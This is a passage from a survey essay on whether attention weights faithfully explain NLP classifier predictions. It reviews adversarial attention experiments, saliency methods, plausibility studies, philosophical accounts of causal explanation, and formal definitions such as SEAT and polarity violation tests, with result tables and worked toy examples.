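Here $b$ is the base model, and TVD is the distance between outputs. With two classes, TVD equals the change in the probability of the positive class. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on making the attention differ, relative to matching the base model's outputs. A single set of parameters has to work for every text in the dataset, so the adversary's attention weights cannot be optimized separately for each text, as they were in the 2019 search.

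Adversaries still turned up. These are the best-performing ones whose attention diverged from the base model's by more than 0.4 on average, on the scale that ends at 0.69:

| Dataset | F1, base model | F1, adversary | Mean change in output | Mean divergence of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
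| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

Even an adversary with $\lambda = 0$, which only imitates the base model, does not match it perfectly. On IMDB, its output differs by 0.011 on average and its attention by 0.043. Raising the attention divergence to 0.405 adds 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points, to the output difference. Raising it to 0.691, close to the maximum, brings the total output difference to 0.038 and lowers F1 to 0.888. The effect is larger on Diabetes, where an adversary with a divergence of 0.646 changes the output by 0.051 and F1 drops to 0.690.

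Wiegreffe and Pinter plotted the change in output against the divergence of attention. A curve that stays flat and rises late supports Jain and Wallace, because it means that attention is easy to manipulate, while a curve that rises at once means that even small changes in attention affect the output. Most of the curves stay flat at first, and on SST the attention could diverge almost without limit while the output stayed the same. The positive class of Diabetes came closest to the opposite shape, which fits Jain and Wallace's own exception. But the results of the text-by-text search lie well below all the curves, so Wiegreffe and Pinter call them a considerable exaggeration. In one IMDB review, about "brilliant and moving performances", that search had moved all the attention to one arbitrary word, whereas the trained adversary still gave several words more than a tenth of the attention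 each.

The definition here is again faithfulness with exclusivity, but applied to models. Attention fails as an explanation if another model of the same kind can reach the same predictions with different weights. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this rests on the model assumption. They connect Jain and Wallace's search with a different assumption, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. The two papers therefore differ on what has to stay fixed when the weights change, although both use the word "faithful".

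The failure of a limited adversary is also weak evidence that attention is hard to manipulate. In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder object that the adversary has to reproduce the base model's mistakes as well as its correct predictions, which pushes it towards the same patterns in the data and so towards similar attention. A network free to make its own mistakes might attend quite differently and be just as accurate. The curves are upper limits on how much predictions must change for attention to differ, since a better adversary could only lower them.

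### Weights as a guide for another network

The remaining test is whether the weights are useful outside the model that produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the BiLSTM with the kind of word-by-word encoder that Jain and Wallace had used for comparison. They imposed a fixed set of attention weights on this network in both training and testing, and measured how well it classified. The adversaries here were trained with $\lambda = 0.001$. The table gives F1 scores alongside the BiLSTM's own.

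| Network | Weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | its own | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM | uniform | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word-level | uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-level | its own | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-level | the BiLSTM's | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-level | the adversary's | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

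The word-level network did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself on all four datasets. It also did better than a BiLSTM with uniform weights. With the adversary's weights, it did poorly on three datasets, and on SST and IMDB it did worse than with no guidance. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that trained attention captures something about the relationship between words and labels that adversarial attention does not.

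Anemia is the exception, since the adversary's weights did as well there as the original ones (0.932 and 0.931). Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the dataset having mostly positive examples and a handful of telltale words in each, which made it hard for the adversary to move far from the original weights. Its divergence was about 0.58, compared with more than 0.61 elsewhere. This explanation is weak, because the IMDB adversary diverged only slightly more, by 0.615, and its weights were useless. Uniform weights already reach 0.873 on Anemia, so performance on the task may simply not depend much on the weights.

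Whether this is a test of explanation depends on the definition of explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that the weights encode a measure of token importance "which is not model-dependent", but faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and one particular model. Weights that are useful to any model show which words predict the label, but the BiLSTM might have reached its own predictions in some other way. The adversary shows that weights can also describe their own model correctly and still be a poor guide for another. On IMDB it classified about as well as the base model, with an F1 of 0.905, so its weights worked well within its own computation. They failed as a guide because its encoder had presumably moved the evidence to other positions, where a network that processes each word separately cannot find it.

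Using F1 as the score is also a problem, because it rewards weights that lead to the right answer. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using correct labels to evaluate faithfulness, since an explanation should account for a model's errors as well as its successes. If the BiLSTM misclassified a review because it relied on the wrong word, weights that accurately reflected this would lower the score. Measuring how often the word-level network agrees with the BiLSTM, right or wrong, would be a better test of faithfulness.

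Attention weights can also be useful without pointing to informative words. In *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020) trained a sentiment classifier on IMDB reviews, adding four meaningless tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", to every review. The classifier could attend only to these tokens and the first five words, though its query still encoded the whole text. With a simple sum after the attention layer, it put 68.0% of its attention on "A" for positive reviews. For negative reviews, it put 93.5% on the meaningless tokens, nearly all of it on "B", "C" and "D". The attention layer was encoding the sentiment in its choice of letter, which Bai and colleagues call a combinatorial shortcut. A second network given those weights could classify very well, but a heatmap of them would not show which words indicated the sentiment.

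Nobody has shown that this happened in Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiment, and their design makes it less likely. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that explanations can encode the prediction when the part that selects the evidence and the part that evaluates it are trained together. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the BiLSTM's attention separately from the word-level network but together with the BiLSTM's own output layer, so a code could have arisen there and the word-level network could have learned to use it. Bai and colleagues suggest first training the later layers on random attention weights, then freezing them, so that no code can develop between them and the attention layer. Wiegreffe and Pinter did not include this control.

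Both sides of the dispute later accepted that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), Jain, Wiegreffe, Pinter and Wallace use attention or gradient scores from one model to select a snippet of text, then train a separate classifier that sees only the snippet. The snippet is a faithful explanation of the second classifier because that classifier had no other input. They state explicitly that the scores need not be faithful to the first model.

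Usefulness may still be a rough sign of faithfulness. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) compares several attribution methods in this two-step set-up. A scaled version of attention and DeepLift performed best, nearly matching classifiers that read the full text, and they also did well in the paper's separate faithfulness evaluation. This partly supports Wiegreffe and Pinter's diagnostic, but the correlation is across methods and might not hold for a particular model.

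### The authors' own conclusion

Wiegreffe and Pinter claim less than their title might suggest. They confirm that adversarial attention exists for BiLSTMs on some classification tasks, as Jain and Wallace had proposed. They write that this should give pause to anyone looking to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation" of the link between inputs and outputs. But they think that neither their paper nor Jain and Wallace's invalidates work that uses attention to offer plausible rationales, and that trained attention learns something meaningful about words and labels. They recommend their tests to researchers who want to check their own model and task. In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, they caution against a "one-size-fits-all stance".

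The choice between plausibility and faithfulness explains only part of the disagreement. In their joint talk, Jain and Wiegreffe say that both sides had always wanted faithful explanations of individual predictions, and that both had found adversarial attention, with varying success. They also offer a second reading of a curve that had seemed to favour attention. On this reading, the plot does not support attention as a faithful explanation, because the changes in output are small and the variation between random seeds is high. So four years later, one of the people who devised the test could read the same plot both ways without changing what she meant by faithful.

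## The view that one must first say what kind of explanation is wanted

The 2019 papers asked whether attention weights explain a prediction, but said little about who wants the explanation or what for. Several later papers argue that these questions must be answered first. A programmer looking for a fault and a patient contesting a diagnosis may need different things from the same heatmap of the weights. And according to philosophers of science, not every explanation cites causes.

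### What is the heatmap for?

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) complain that papers on attention often leave the goal of the explanation unclear and rarely name its user. Where they could work these out, the goal was often to find the input tokens that matter most to a prediction, and the user was typically a model developer. Developers need faithfulness and care less about plausibility, because the model they want to understand or repair may not reason as a person would.

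For this goal and this user, Bastings and Filippova see no reason to use attention. They recommend what they call saliency methods, which are designed to score each input token by its relevance to the output, for example by using gradients or erasing words. These methods usually account for the whole computation, from the word embeddings to the prediction. Attention weights describe only one point in it, where each vector may already contain information from other words. Bastings and Filippova also find it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients when they could have just used the gradients.

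The toy review of "slow", "dull" and "waste" shows what a saliency method adds. One common method multiplies the gradient of the output by the input. If we hold the attention weights fixed and start from the encoder's vectors, the gradient of the score with respect to $h_t$ is $a_t\theta$, so the token's saliency is

$$a_t\,\theta \cdot h_t = a_t z_t.$$

These are the products already worked out for the toy review: 0.1 for "slow", 0.3 for "dull" and 1.6 for "waste". Attention gives "slow" and "dull" the same weight, although "dull" contributed three times as much to the score. Unlike an attention weight, a saliency score is negative when a word counts against the label. A full saliency method would also carry the gradient back through the encoder to the words.

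One could reply that attention needs no extra computation, since the model computes the weights anyway. Bastings and Filippova answer that a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass through the network, so computation is no reason to reject gradients. Methods that erase words need more of it, with one run for the full text and another for each token, so an average IMDB review of 179 tokens takes 180 runs.

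A more serious difficulty is that "use a saliency method" doesn't tell a developer which one to use. Bastings and Filippova endorse none in particular and acknowledge that some are unreliable. Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, compared several on BERT and RoBERTa, two pretrained transformers. They replaced the words that each method ranked highest with padding and measured how far the log-probability of the predicted class fell. A larger fall suggests a more faithful ranking. They also had GPT-4 pick out the influential words as a human reader would, from the text and the predicted label alone. These are the average falls for short texts from 20 Newsgroups:

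| Source of the ranking | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 5.97 | 5.47 |
| LIME | 3.51 | 3.13 |
| GPT-4 | 3.27 | 3.43 |
| Raw attention | 2.23 | 0.95 |
| Gradient × input | 1.17 | 1.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.96 | 1.25 |
| Attention rollout (weights merged across layers) | 0.63 | 0.58 |

Shapley values and LIME both alter the input many times and record what the model does. They did much better than raw attention, although a test that also alters the input probably favours them. The two gradient methods did worse than raw attention on BERT and only slightly better on RoBERTa. So a method designed for the developer's purpose doesn't necessarily serve it better than attention, and the developer still has to check whether it does.

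Bastings and Filippova limit their criticism to one goal and one user. They consider it perfectly justified to study what attention does inside a model, such as the distinct functions of different heads. They also accept that attention may become a useful explanation for other users. Their example is an experiment in which people finished a task faster with attention trained under supervision than with random or ordinary attention. Saliency also has limits. A list of scores for separate words is an explanation "only in a very narrow sense" and cannot show, for instance, that two words matter only in combination.

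### Explanations that people find convincing

For some users, a good explanation might be one that makes sense to them. By that standard, attention is a good explanation only if people find that it makes sense, and researchers have tested this in several ways.

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, showed annotators texts with their three most heavily weighted words and asked whether those words were relevant to the model's prediction. The model's tasks were classifying IMDB reviews and answering questions about the short artificial stories in the bAbI dataset. For each task, the annotators saw 100 texts with the model's own weights and 100 with the weights shuffled, in mixed order. They found the model's own top words relevant in 84% of the reviews and 98.5% of the stories, compared with 12% and 22% after shuffling. They also agreed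 closely with one another, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 for the reviews and 0.82 for the stories, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

Attention does very well by this standard, but the kappa scores measure only agreement among the judges, who could not see how the model had used the words. On the reviews, shuffling made most heatmaps meaningless to the judges but lowered the share of correct predictions only from 91% to 84%. On the stories, the share fell from 98% to 24%. For the reviews, people's approval of a heatmap is therefore weak evidence that the model needed those weights. A "relevant" word may also suggest the wrong sentiment. In "This is a great movie. Too bad it is not available on home video", the top three words were "great", "too" and "bad".

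Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot (2025) reached a much less favourable result in *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders*. They trained a network with two recurrent encoders to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Each word's attention weight depended on how similar its vector was to a vector for the whole other sentence. For the pairs in which the second sentence does follow, they compared the weights with the words human annotators had marked in advance, about 18% of all words. For comparison, they also built a simple heatmap without using the model, scoring each word by its similarity to the words of the other sentence and leaving out words such as "the".

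The rival map matched the human highlights reasonably well, with a correlation of about 0.52, but the attention map didn't. Nguyen and colleagues measured how well the human highlights and the attention map picked out the rival map's high-scoring words, using a cut-off of 0.7. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the human highlights reached 0.65 and attention 0.56. The model put much of its attention on determiners and punctuation, while the annotators had mostly marked nouns, verbs and adjectives. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that attention here has "very low plausibility".

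The two studies used different tasks and models, and they measured plausibility differently. A judge who sees three highlighted words can often think of a reason why they matter, while an annotator who marks words beforehand has no heatmap to sway them. The annotators were also told to mark the less obvious words and to skip any that both sentences shared. A model that matched identical words would have scored badly, even though many readers would accept those words as a reason. So even people who agree to define explanation by plausibility have to say whose judgement counts and what question the judges should answer.

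Other researchers have used eye movements, which don't depend on what readers say. In *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (2022), a sentiment classifier and human readers shared about half of their most important words on one dataset and about 40% on another, with a window of four words. The classifier's attention overlapped more with the readers' eye movements than with random values. *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) tracked the eyes of 23 people as they read film plots to answer questions. Recurrent and convolutional models performed better the more their attention resembled the readers'. XLNet, a transformer and the best model in the comparison, showed no such relationship. Resemblance to human reading is therefore not a reliable sign that a model performs well, let alone that its heatmap is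 faithful.

### Should an explanation try to convince?

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that pursuing plausibility is a mistake. People give explanations to teach, to assign blame or to justify themselves, among other reasons. The explainer wants to persuade, while the recipient wants to understand how the decision came about and can then judge whether the steps were sensible. A system built to produce convincing explanations is therefore designed for a different goal from its user's. The conflict matters most when the model is wrong, because a convincing account then makes the error harder to find. Jacovi and Goldberg compare this with the difference between an innocent mistake and a lie, and call it an ethical issue.

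They imagine a film review that reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short". One part of a system has learned to select words the way people highlight them, and a second part classifies the review from those words alone. Suppose that the first part wrongly treats the review as negative because of the word "Iran", and that changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the decision. People avoid giving a country's name as a reason, so the first part selects "disappointed" instead. The user sees what looks like a harmless misreading and never learns of the prejudice, because a plausible heatmap can omit words that the model uses.

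Plausibility and faithfulness often coincide, which is compatible with Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to making plausibility the aim. In Lu and Ma's results, GPT-4's choice of words made sense to people (on two other datasets, its rankings correlated at 0.71 to 0.86 with those of an NLP researcher) and was also more faithful than attention by the measure in the table. But GPT-4 had no access to the models. Its choices did well because the models mostly relied on words that a person would also pick. The same procedure would presumably fail on a model that had learned to rely on "Iran", and people most need explanations for models like that.

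Jacovi and Goldberg still think the audience matters, because a faithful explanation can mislead people who misunderstand how it works. Their main example is the two-part system, whose highlights count as faithful because the classifier saw nothing else. A reader will assume that the classifier responded to the meaning of the highlighted words, but the first part might have signalled its own decision through their positions. Jacovi and Goldberg trained another model to guess such a system's decisions on IMDB from the positions alone, and it was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They note that this doesn't prove the classifier used the signal. They want "aligned" faithfulness, meaning that the explanation is accurate and also works in the way its readers suppose.

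A reader might take highlighted words as a summary of everything the model relied on, or as evidence for a decision already made. To guarantee the second reading, Jacovi and Goldberg propose that the model first classify the full text, and that another component then select words from which the model reaches the same decision. In the toy review, "waste" passes this check because on its own it gets all the attention and the score stays at 2.0. "Dull" alone gives 3.0 and "slow" alone gives 1.0, and both scores still mean "negative". All three words therefore support the decision, and the check cannot show which mattered most. Jacovi and Goldberg recognise that many selections can pass, and look for the more informative ones by asking why the model chose one class rather than another.

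### Can attention weights give causes?

In *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) think researchers have mistaken the kind of explanation that attention can offer. They survey philosophical theories in which an explanation may be a logical derivation, an account of causes, or whatever gives the audience a sense of understanding. They argue that NLP researchers talk as if they were giving causal explanations, and conclude that attention weights cannot provide these "by definition".

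Their argument relies on the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account, in which a causal explanation shows how the outcome would have differed if its causes had been different. Finding this out requires a surgical intervention, which changes one variable while the relevant others stay fixed. Jain and Wallace's search for alternative weights and Serrano and Smith's erasures are attempts at such interventions. But attention receives its input from a long series of earlier computations, so Grimsley and colleagues take the relevant system to be the attention layer together with everything before it. Nobody can change the attention while holding all of that constant in the required way. Without surgical interventions, we cannot establish a causal link, and so cannot give a causal explanation.

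They also argue, against Jain and Wallace, that a strange alternative heatmap may show a real causal relationship, and that an explanation isn't wrong just because people find it surprising.

In their main argument, Grimsley and colleagues set too high a standard for a "surgical" intervention. They illustrate it with a diagram in which one variable affects another only through variables in between. They say a surgical intervention is impossible here because nobody can hold the intermediate variables fixed and still produce the effect. But a light switch affects a lamp only through the current in the wire, and flipping the switch still explains why the lamp came on. As philosophers usually read Woodward, an intervention on a cause must affect the outcome only through that cause, but the steps between the cause and the outcome can change.

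By this more ordinary standard, attention is unusually easy to intervene on. Anyone with access to the network can overwrite the weights and leave the encoder's vectors and the output layer exactly as they were. If we swap the weights of "dull" and "waste" in the toy review, the score becomes

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 2 = 2.7.$$

Nothing else upstream of the score has changed, so the new weights caused the rise from 2.0 to 2.7.

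The argument does show that this experiment reveals only what the output layer does when the weighted average changes, not what part the word "waste" played in the decision. The word also affects the encoder's vectors, and the weights depend on those. The network might never compute the swapped weights for any real review, which was Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint. To learn what the word did, one would have to change it and run the whole network again. Even that experiment fails the stricter standard, because a word reaches the output only through the layers in between. Grimsley and colleagues largely accept this, writing that the deep structure of these models prevents causal explanation by manipulating their parts. But because the argument rules out nearly every method, it gives no reason to reject attention in particular.

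Grimsley and colleagues recommend that researchers look for non-causal explanations instead. One kind is mathematical. For example, the layout of the bridges in the old city of Königsberg, drawn as a graph, explains why nobody can cross each bridge exactly once in a single walk. A second kind uses a model of a system to explain what the system does, and separately justifies the connection between the two. A third, the minimal-model explanation, shows why the differences between systems don't matter to the behaviour they share.

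Some results in the attention dispute already fit these descriptions. The score of the toy review is 2.0 for any weights that treat "slow" and "dull" equally, which follows from two equations without any experiment. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that a long review has many free weights and only one output, which is a mathematical reason why adversarial attention is easy to find. But these explanations are about why predictions don't change, or about models in general, and don't explain why the model called this review negative. Grimsley and colleagues themselves list what people need from explainable systems, including ways to hold developers accountable and steps a person can take to get a different decision. Those needs require knowledge of causes, so non-causal explanations can add to causal ones but cannot replace them here.

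### Weights as evidence

Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, divide every explanation into two parts. The first is evidence $e$, which is objective information taken from the model, such as attention weights or gradients. The second is an interpretation $g$, which gives the evidence a meaning. For a model $M$ that receives an input $x$ and predicts $\hat{y}$, the explanation is

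$$E = g(e, x, \hat{y}, M),$$

and it has to answer a "why" question that a user has asked. Attention weights by themselves are therefore only evidence. They have no meaning until someone interprets them, and they are neither faithful nor unfaithful. Faithfulness depends on whether the interpretation correctly describes how the model uses the evidence.

In the toy review the evidence is the three numbers 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. A reader could interpret them in several ways:

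| Interpretation | Is it true of the toy review? |
|---|---|
| Each weight is that vector's share of the weighted average | Yes, by construction |
| Each weight is that token's share of the score | Yes for "waste" (1.6 of 2.0), but "slow" supplied 5% and "dull" 15% |
| The token with the largest weight carries the strongest evidence | No, "dull" has 3 and "waste" has 2 |
| The score would fall without the vector at "waste" | No, it stays at 2.0 once the other weights are scaled up |

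The same heatmap fits all four statements, so the two sides could agree about the weights and still disagree about what the weights explained.

Rizzo and colleagues say that research has disproved the usual interpretation of attention, in which each weight describes how important its token is to the output. Their conclusion is too strong, even in their own terms, because they define faithfulness as a matter of degree. The 2019 experiments found that this interpretation often fails for recurrent classifiers and does better when the encoder processes each word separately.

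Their attempt to put a number on faithfulness is less convincing. They suggest multiplying the faithfulness of the interpretation at each step, $\phi_i$, by the "explanatory potential" of the evidence, $\epsilon_i$, and adding up the results:

$$\Phi = \sum_i \epsilon_i \phi_i$$

For attention, they take the explanatory potential to be the attention layer's share of the model's parameters. If this share is 2% and $\phi$ can be at most 1, even a perfectly accurate interpretation of the weights would score only 0.02. But the number of parameters in a layer is a poor guide to its influence, since a small layer can determine which of the encoder's vectors reach the output.

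The framework also leaves open how to establish that an interpretation is faithful. If the model's design does not guarantee faithfulness, Rizzo and colleagues say it can be proved formally or tested against stated requirements. When they wrote, several tests existed, but they knew of no proofs.

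## Formal definitions that list conditions attention must meet

Proving that an explanation is faithful requires a precise definition of faithfulness. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Are Interpretations Fairly Evaluated?*, argue that testing faithfulness fairly requires one too. Bibal and colleagues summarise the paper's position as saying that the debate about attention is premature because good definitions of explanation do not exist yet.

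### Definition first

Researchers often design an explanation method by intuition and then score it with a metric chosen separately. If the method scores badly, it may be a bad method, or the metric may measure something the method was never meant to capture. To avoid this ambiguity, Liu and colleagues propose a "definition driven pipeline", in which researchers first define what makes part of a text important, then derive both the method and the metric from that definition.

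In their own definition, the important parts of a text are those whose distortion most reduces the model's confidence in its prediction. If $f_c(x)$ is the probability of the predicted class $c$ for the text $x$, the task is to find the distorted text $x^*$ that solves

$$\min_{x^*} \; f_c(x^*) - f_c(x)$$

within some limit on the distortion. Several familiar methods turn out to be exact or approximate solutions for different limits:

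| Permitted distortion | Methods that follow from it |
|---|---|
| Shift the word embeddings by a total distance of at most $\epsilon$ | Plain, smoothed and iterated gradients |
| Set the embeddings of at most $s$ words to zero | Input × gradient, integrated gradients |
| Set at most $s$ attention weights to zero | Ranking by attention weight |

In the toy review of "slow", "dull" and "waste", each word's importance depends on the limit. If we distort the encoder's vectors and hold the attention weights fixed, the gradient at each vector is $a_t\theta$, so the most damaging small shift moves the three vectors in the proportions 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which are the attention weights. Setting a vector to zero or blocking its attention weight instead removes its product $a_t z_t$ from the score, which gives 0.1, 0.3 and 1.6. So in this case attention weights exactly solve the problem that leads to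 gradients, but only approximately solve the problem designed for attention. If we scale up the remaining weights after blocking one, as Serrano and Smith did, "waste" has no importance.

Liu and colleagues compared six methods on sentiment and news classification, using recurrent networks and BERT and 300 test texts per dataset. Methods tended to score best on the metric derived from their own definition. Ranking by attention scored best when the metric involved blocking attention weights, but it scored as less faithful than input × gradient and integrated gradients when the metric involved erasing words. When no method matched the metric, their order was fairly random.

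This result is almost guaranteed, because a method designed to minimise a quantity should do well when that quantity is measured. It is still a good argument against Jain and Wallace's consistency condition. If attention and gradients measure different things, a weak correlation between them doesn't show which one is unfaithful. Liu and colleagues also doubt the exclusivity condition. They draw a toy function on which a tiny change to the input completely changes the gradient explanation but not the prediction, and they think it would be rash to call gradients unfaithful for that reason.

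The pipeline includes no rule for choosing which definition to start from. Liu and colleagues give explanations from different definitions equal status and call the choice of metric "rather a subjective task" that depends on the application and the audience. Three proposals from 2022 are less neutral, and each lists conditions that attention should meet.

### SEAT: a stable substitute for attention

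Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SEAT*, start from the complaint that attention is unstable. They changed "This film is just plain horrible" to "This movie is just plain terrible", and a network with ordinary attention went from 99.9% confident that the review was negative to 59.2% confident that it was positive. The heatmap changed too. They propose replacing the attention weights $w$ with other weights $\tilde w$, and offer what they call a first rigorous definition of a suitable replacement, a Stable and Explainable Attention (SEAT). For every input $x$, it must satisfy

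$$D_1\big(y(x,\tilde w),\, y(x,w)\big) \le \gamma \qquad \text{(closeness of prediction)}$$

$$V_k\big(\tilde w(x),\, w(x)\big) \ge \beta \qquad \text{(similarity of explainability)}$$

$$D_2\big(y(x,\tilde w),\, y(x,\tilde w+\delta)\big) \le \alpha \;\text{ for all } \|\delta\| \le R \qquad \text{(stability)}$$

Here $y(x,w)$ is the prediction that the network makes with weights $w$, and $D_1$ and $D_2$ are measures of the difference between two predictions. The overlap $V_k$ is the share of the $k$ most heavily weighted tokens that the two sets of weights have in common. The new weights must give nearly the same prediction as the old ones and rank mostly the same tokens highest. A small change $\delta$ to the new weights must hardly affect the prediction. Hu and colleagues want $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ small, $\beta$ close to 1 and $R$ large, and they set $k$ to 7 in their experiments.

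These conditions are weaker than they look. Hu and colleagues write that $\gamma = 0$ makes the two sets of weights identical, but different weights gave the same prediction in the toy review, and *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) cites a proof that, under certain assumptions, infinitely many sets of weights can give the same prediction. The overlap also doesn't measure how large the weights are. Weights of 0.333, 0.333 and 0.334 give the same prediction and still rank "waste" first, although a heatmap of them would be almost uniform.

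A bigger problem with the stability condition is that, in a single-layer classifier, a SEAT with exactly the original predictions cannot be more stable, as the condition measures it, than the original attention. The definition replaces only the attention and keeps the rest of the model, so adding $\delta$ to either set of weights changes the score by the same amount, $\sum_t \delta_t z_t$. Since the two sets also give the same prediction, they are equally stable.

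Hu and colleagues describe $R = \infty$ and $\alpha = 0$ as the ideal, where no change to the weights, however large, would affect the prediction. Jain and Wallace would regard this as the clearest possible case of attention that explains nothing. The two views are compatible for small changes, because exclusivity requires only that *very* different weights change the output.

The experiments tested something closer to the original complaint. Hu and colleagues trained recurrent networks and BERT with a penalty for each condition, then disturbed the input rather than the weights. These are their results for BERT on SST, the film-review sentences, with a little noise added to the embeddings:

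| Penalties used in training | Divergence of attention | Change in prediction | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary attention) | 0.140 | 2.617 | 0.912 |
| Stability only | 0.114 | 0.056 | 0.909 |
| Similarity only | 0.006 | 0.157 | 0.907 |
| Both | 0.0000002 | 0.028 | 0.909 |

The changes in prediction must have been rescaled, since total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so only their relative sizes are informative. Both the heatmap and the prediction became far steadier, with almost no loss of accuracy. The stability penalty on its own steadied the prediction, which is all the stability condition covers, but did little to steady the heatmap.

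SEAT also did better on measures that do not refer to the original attention. For BERT on SST, comprehensiveness, the fall in confidence when the highlighted words are removed, rose from 0.003 to 0.497. Sufficiency, the fall in confidence when only those words remain, went from 0.310 to 0. This is the best evidence that the new heatmaps are more faithful, but they are faithful to the new network. The old one might have reached similar predictions in another way.

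A definition that measures similarity to the original attention assumes that the original was roughly right. Hu and colleagues make this assumption openly, writing that the rank of a weight determines its token's importance and describing $k$ as prior knowledge about how many tokens matter. The assumption can be badly wrong. Bibal and colleagues describe experiments in which Pruthi and colleagues (2020) trained models on gender-biased data and penalised them for attending to words such as pronouns. The models kept using those words, but their attention maps no longer highlighted them. A SEAT with $\beta$ close to 1 would have to highlight nearly the same tokens as those maps, so it would hide the bias too. Similarly, a SEAT for Bai and colleagues' classifier, which attended mostly to meaningless letters, would have to highlight letters.

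The objection goes further, because the similarity condition applies to every input. If changing "horrible" to "terrible" makes the original attention highlight different words, a replacement that resembles the original on both sentences has to change its highlights too. The definition therefore keeps some of the instability it was meant to remove. Different random seeds cause the same problem, since each training run produces its own original attention for the replacement to resemble. SEAT makes sense as a repair for someone whose only objection to attention is its instability, but as a definition of faithful explanation it assumes what it needs to show, that the original attention is otherwise faithful.

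Later definitions differ on whether to use ordinary attention as the standard. *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) extends the approach to networks that process graphs and still requires nearly the same top tokens as ordinary attention. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, examine a related definition for transformers that classify images. It requires the most heavily weighted parts of the image, and the prediction, to stay nearly the same when the image changes slightly. This definition doesn't presume that ordinary attention is right, but a heatmap that always highlighted the same corner of the image would meet its first requirement. Kurek and colleagues say the definition seems to emphasise stability alone. They broadly reproduced the original experiments, but found a counterexample to one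 of the original theorems and judged the proof of another insufficient.

In practice, attention can be stable without being faithful. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) studies networks that detect faked speech and compares their attention with the effects of interventions. The attention was numerically stable in both settings tested, but it tracked the effects in only one, with a correlation of 0.62. In the other, the correlation was −0.28 and not statistically significant.

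### Getting the sign right

A heatmap can also mislead by highlighting a word that counted against the prediction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) argue in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* that a faithful explanation needs at least two properties. The size of each score should reflect how much the token matters ("importance correlation"), and its sign should show whether the token supports or suppresses the prediction ("polarity consistency"). They found that existing tests checked only the first property, so they designed one for the second.

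The test takes the token $x^*$ with the largest score in absolute value and measures how removing it changes the model's confidence in its predicted class $\hat y$:

$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat y}$$

This is a signed version of leave-one-out importance, positive if the token supported the prediction. If $e^*$ is the token's score in the explanation, there is a violation whenever

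$$e^* \cdot \Delta C < 0,$$

that is, whenever the score and the measured effect have opposite signs.

Attention weights are never negative, so raw attention fails this test whenever the token with the largest weight suppresses the prediction. Suppose a review contains only "dull" and "charming", with evidence for "negative" of 3 and −1 and attention weights of 0.4 and 0.6. The score is $0.4 \times 3 - 0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$, which gives "negative" a probability of 0.65. "Charming" has the largest weight, but removing it shifts all the attention to "dull" and raises the probability to 0.95, which is a violation. Multiplying each weight by the gradient of the score with respect to that weight gives $a_t z_t$ again, here 1.2 for "dull" and −0.6 for "charming". This ranks "dull" first with a positive score, and removing it lowers the probability to 0.27, so there is no violation.

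Liu and colleagues tested nine methods on nine datasets. They removed tokens in three ways (deleting them, setting their attention to zero or masking them), and the table gives the average share of violations. The first column of figures covers attention layers added to recurrent and convolutional networks, including some that answer questions about images. The second covers VisualBERT and LXMERT, two transformers that answer questions about images.

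| Method | Added attention layer | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Raw attention | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Attention × length of the token's vector | 24.4% | 42.3% |
| Attention rollout | – | 43.4% |
| Partial relevance propagation | – | 46.1% |
| Attention × gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |
| Transformer attention attribution | – | 26.5% |
| Generic attention attribution | – | 21.2% |
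| Input × gradient | 12.1% | 50.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% |

Raw attention was only slightly better than random scores on the transformers. The attention-based methods that use gradients did best in both columns, but even the best of them got the sign of the top token wrong in about a fifth of cases on the transformers. These results don't cover text-only transformers. The difference between the columns may have to do with depth, since violations also increased when Liu and colleagues added layers to text classifiers.

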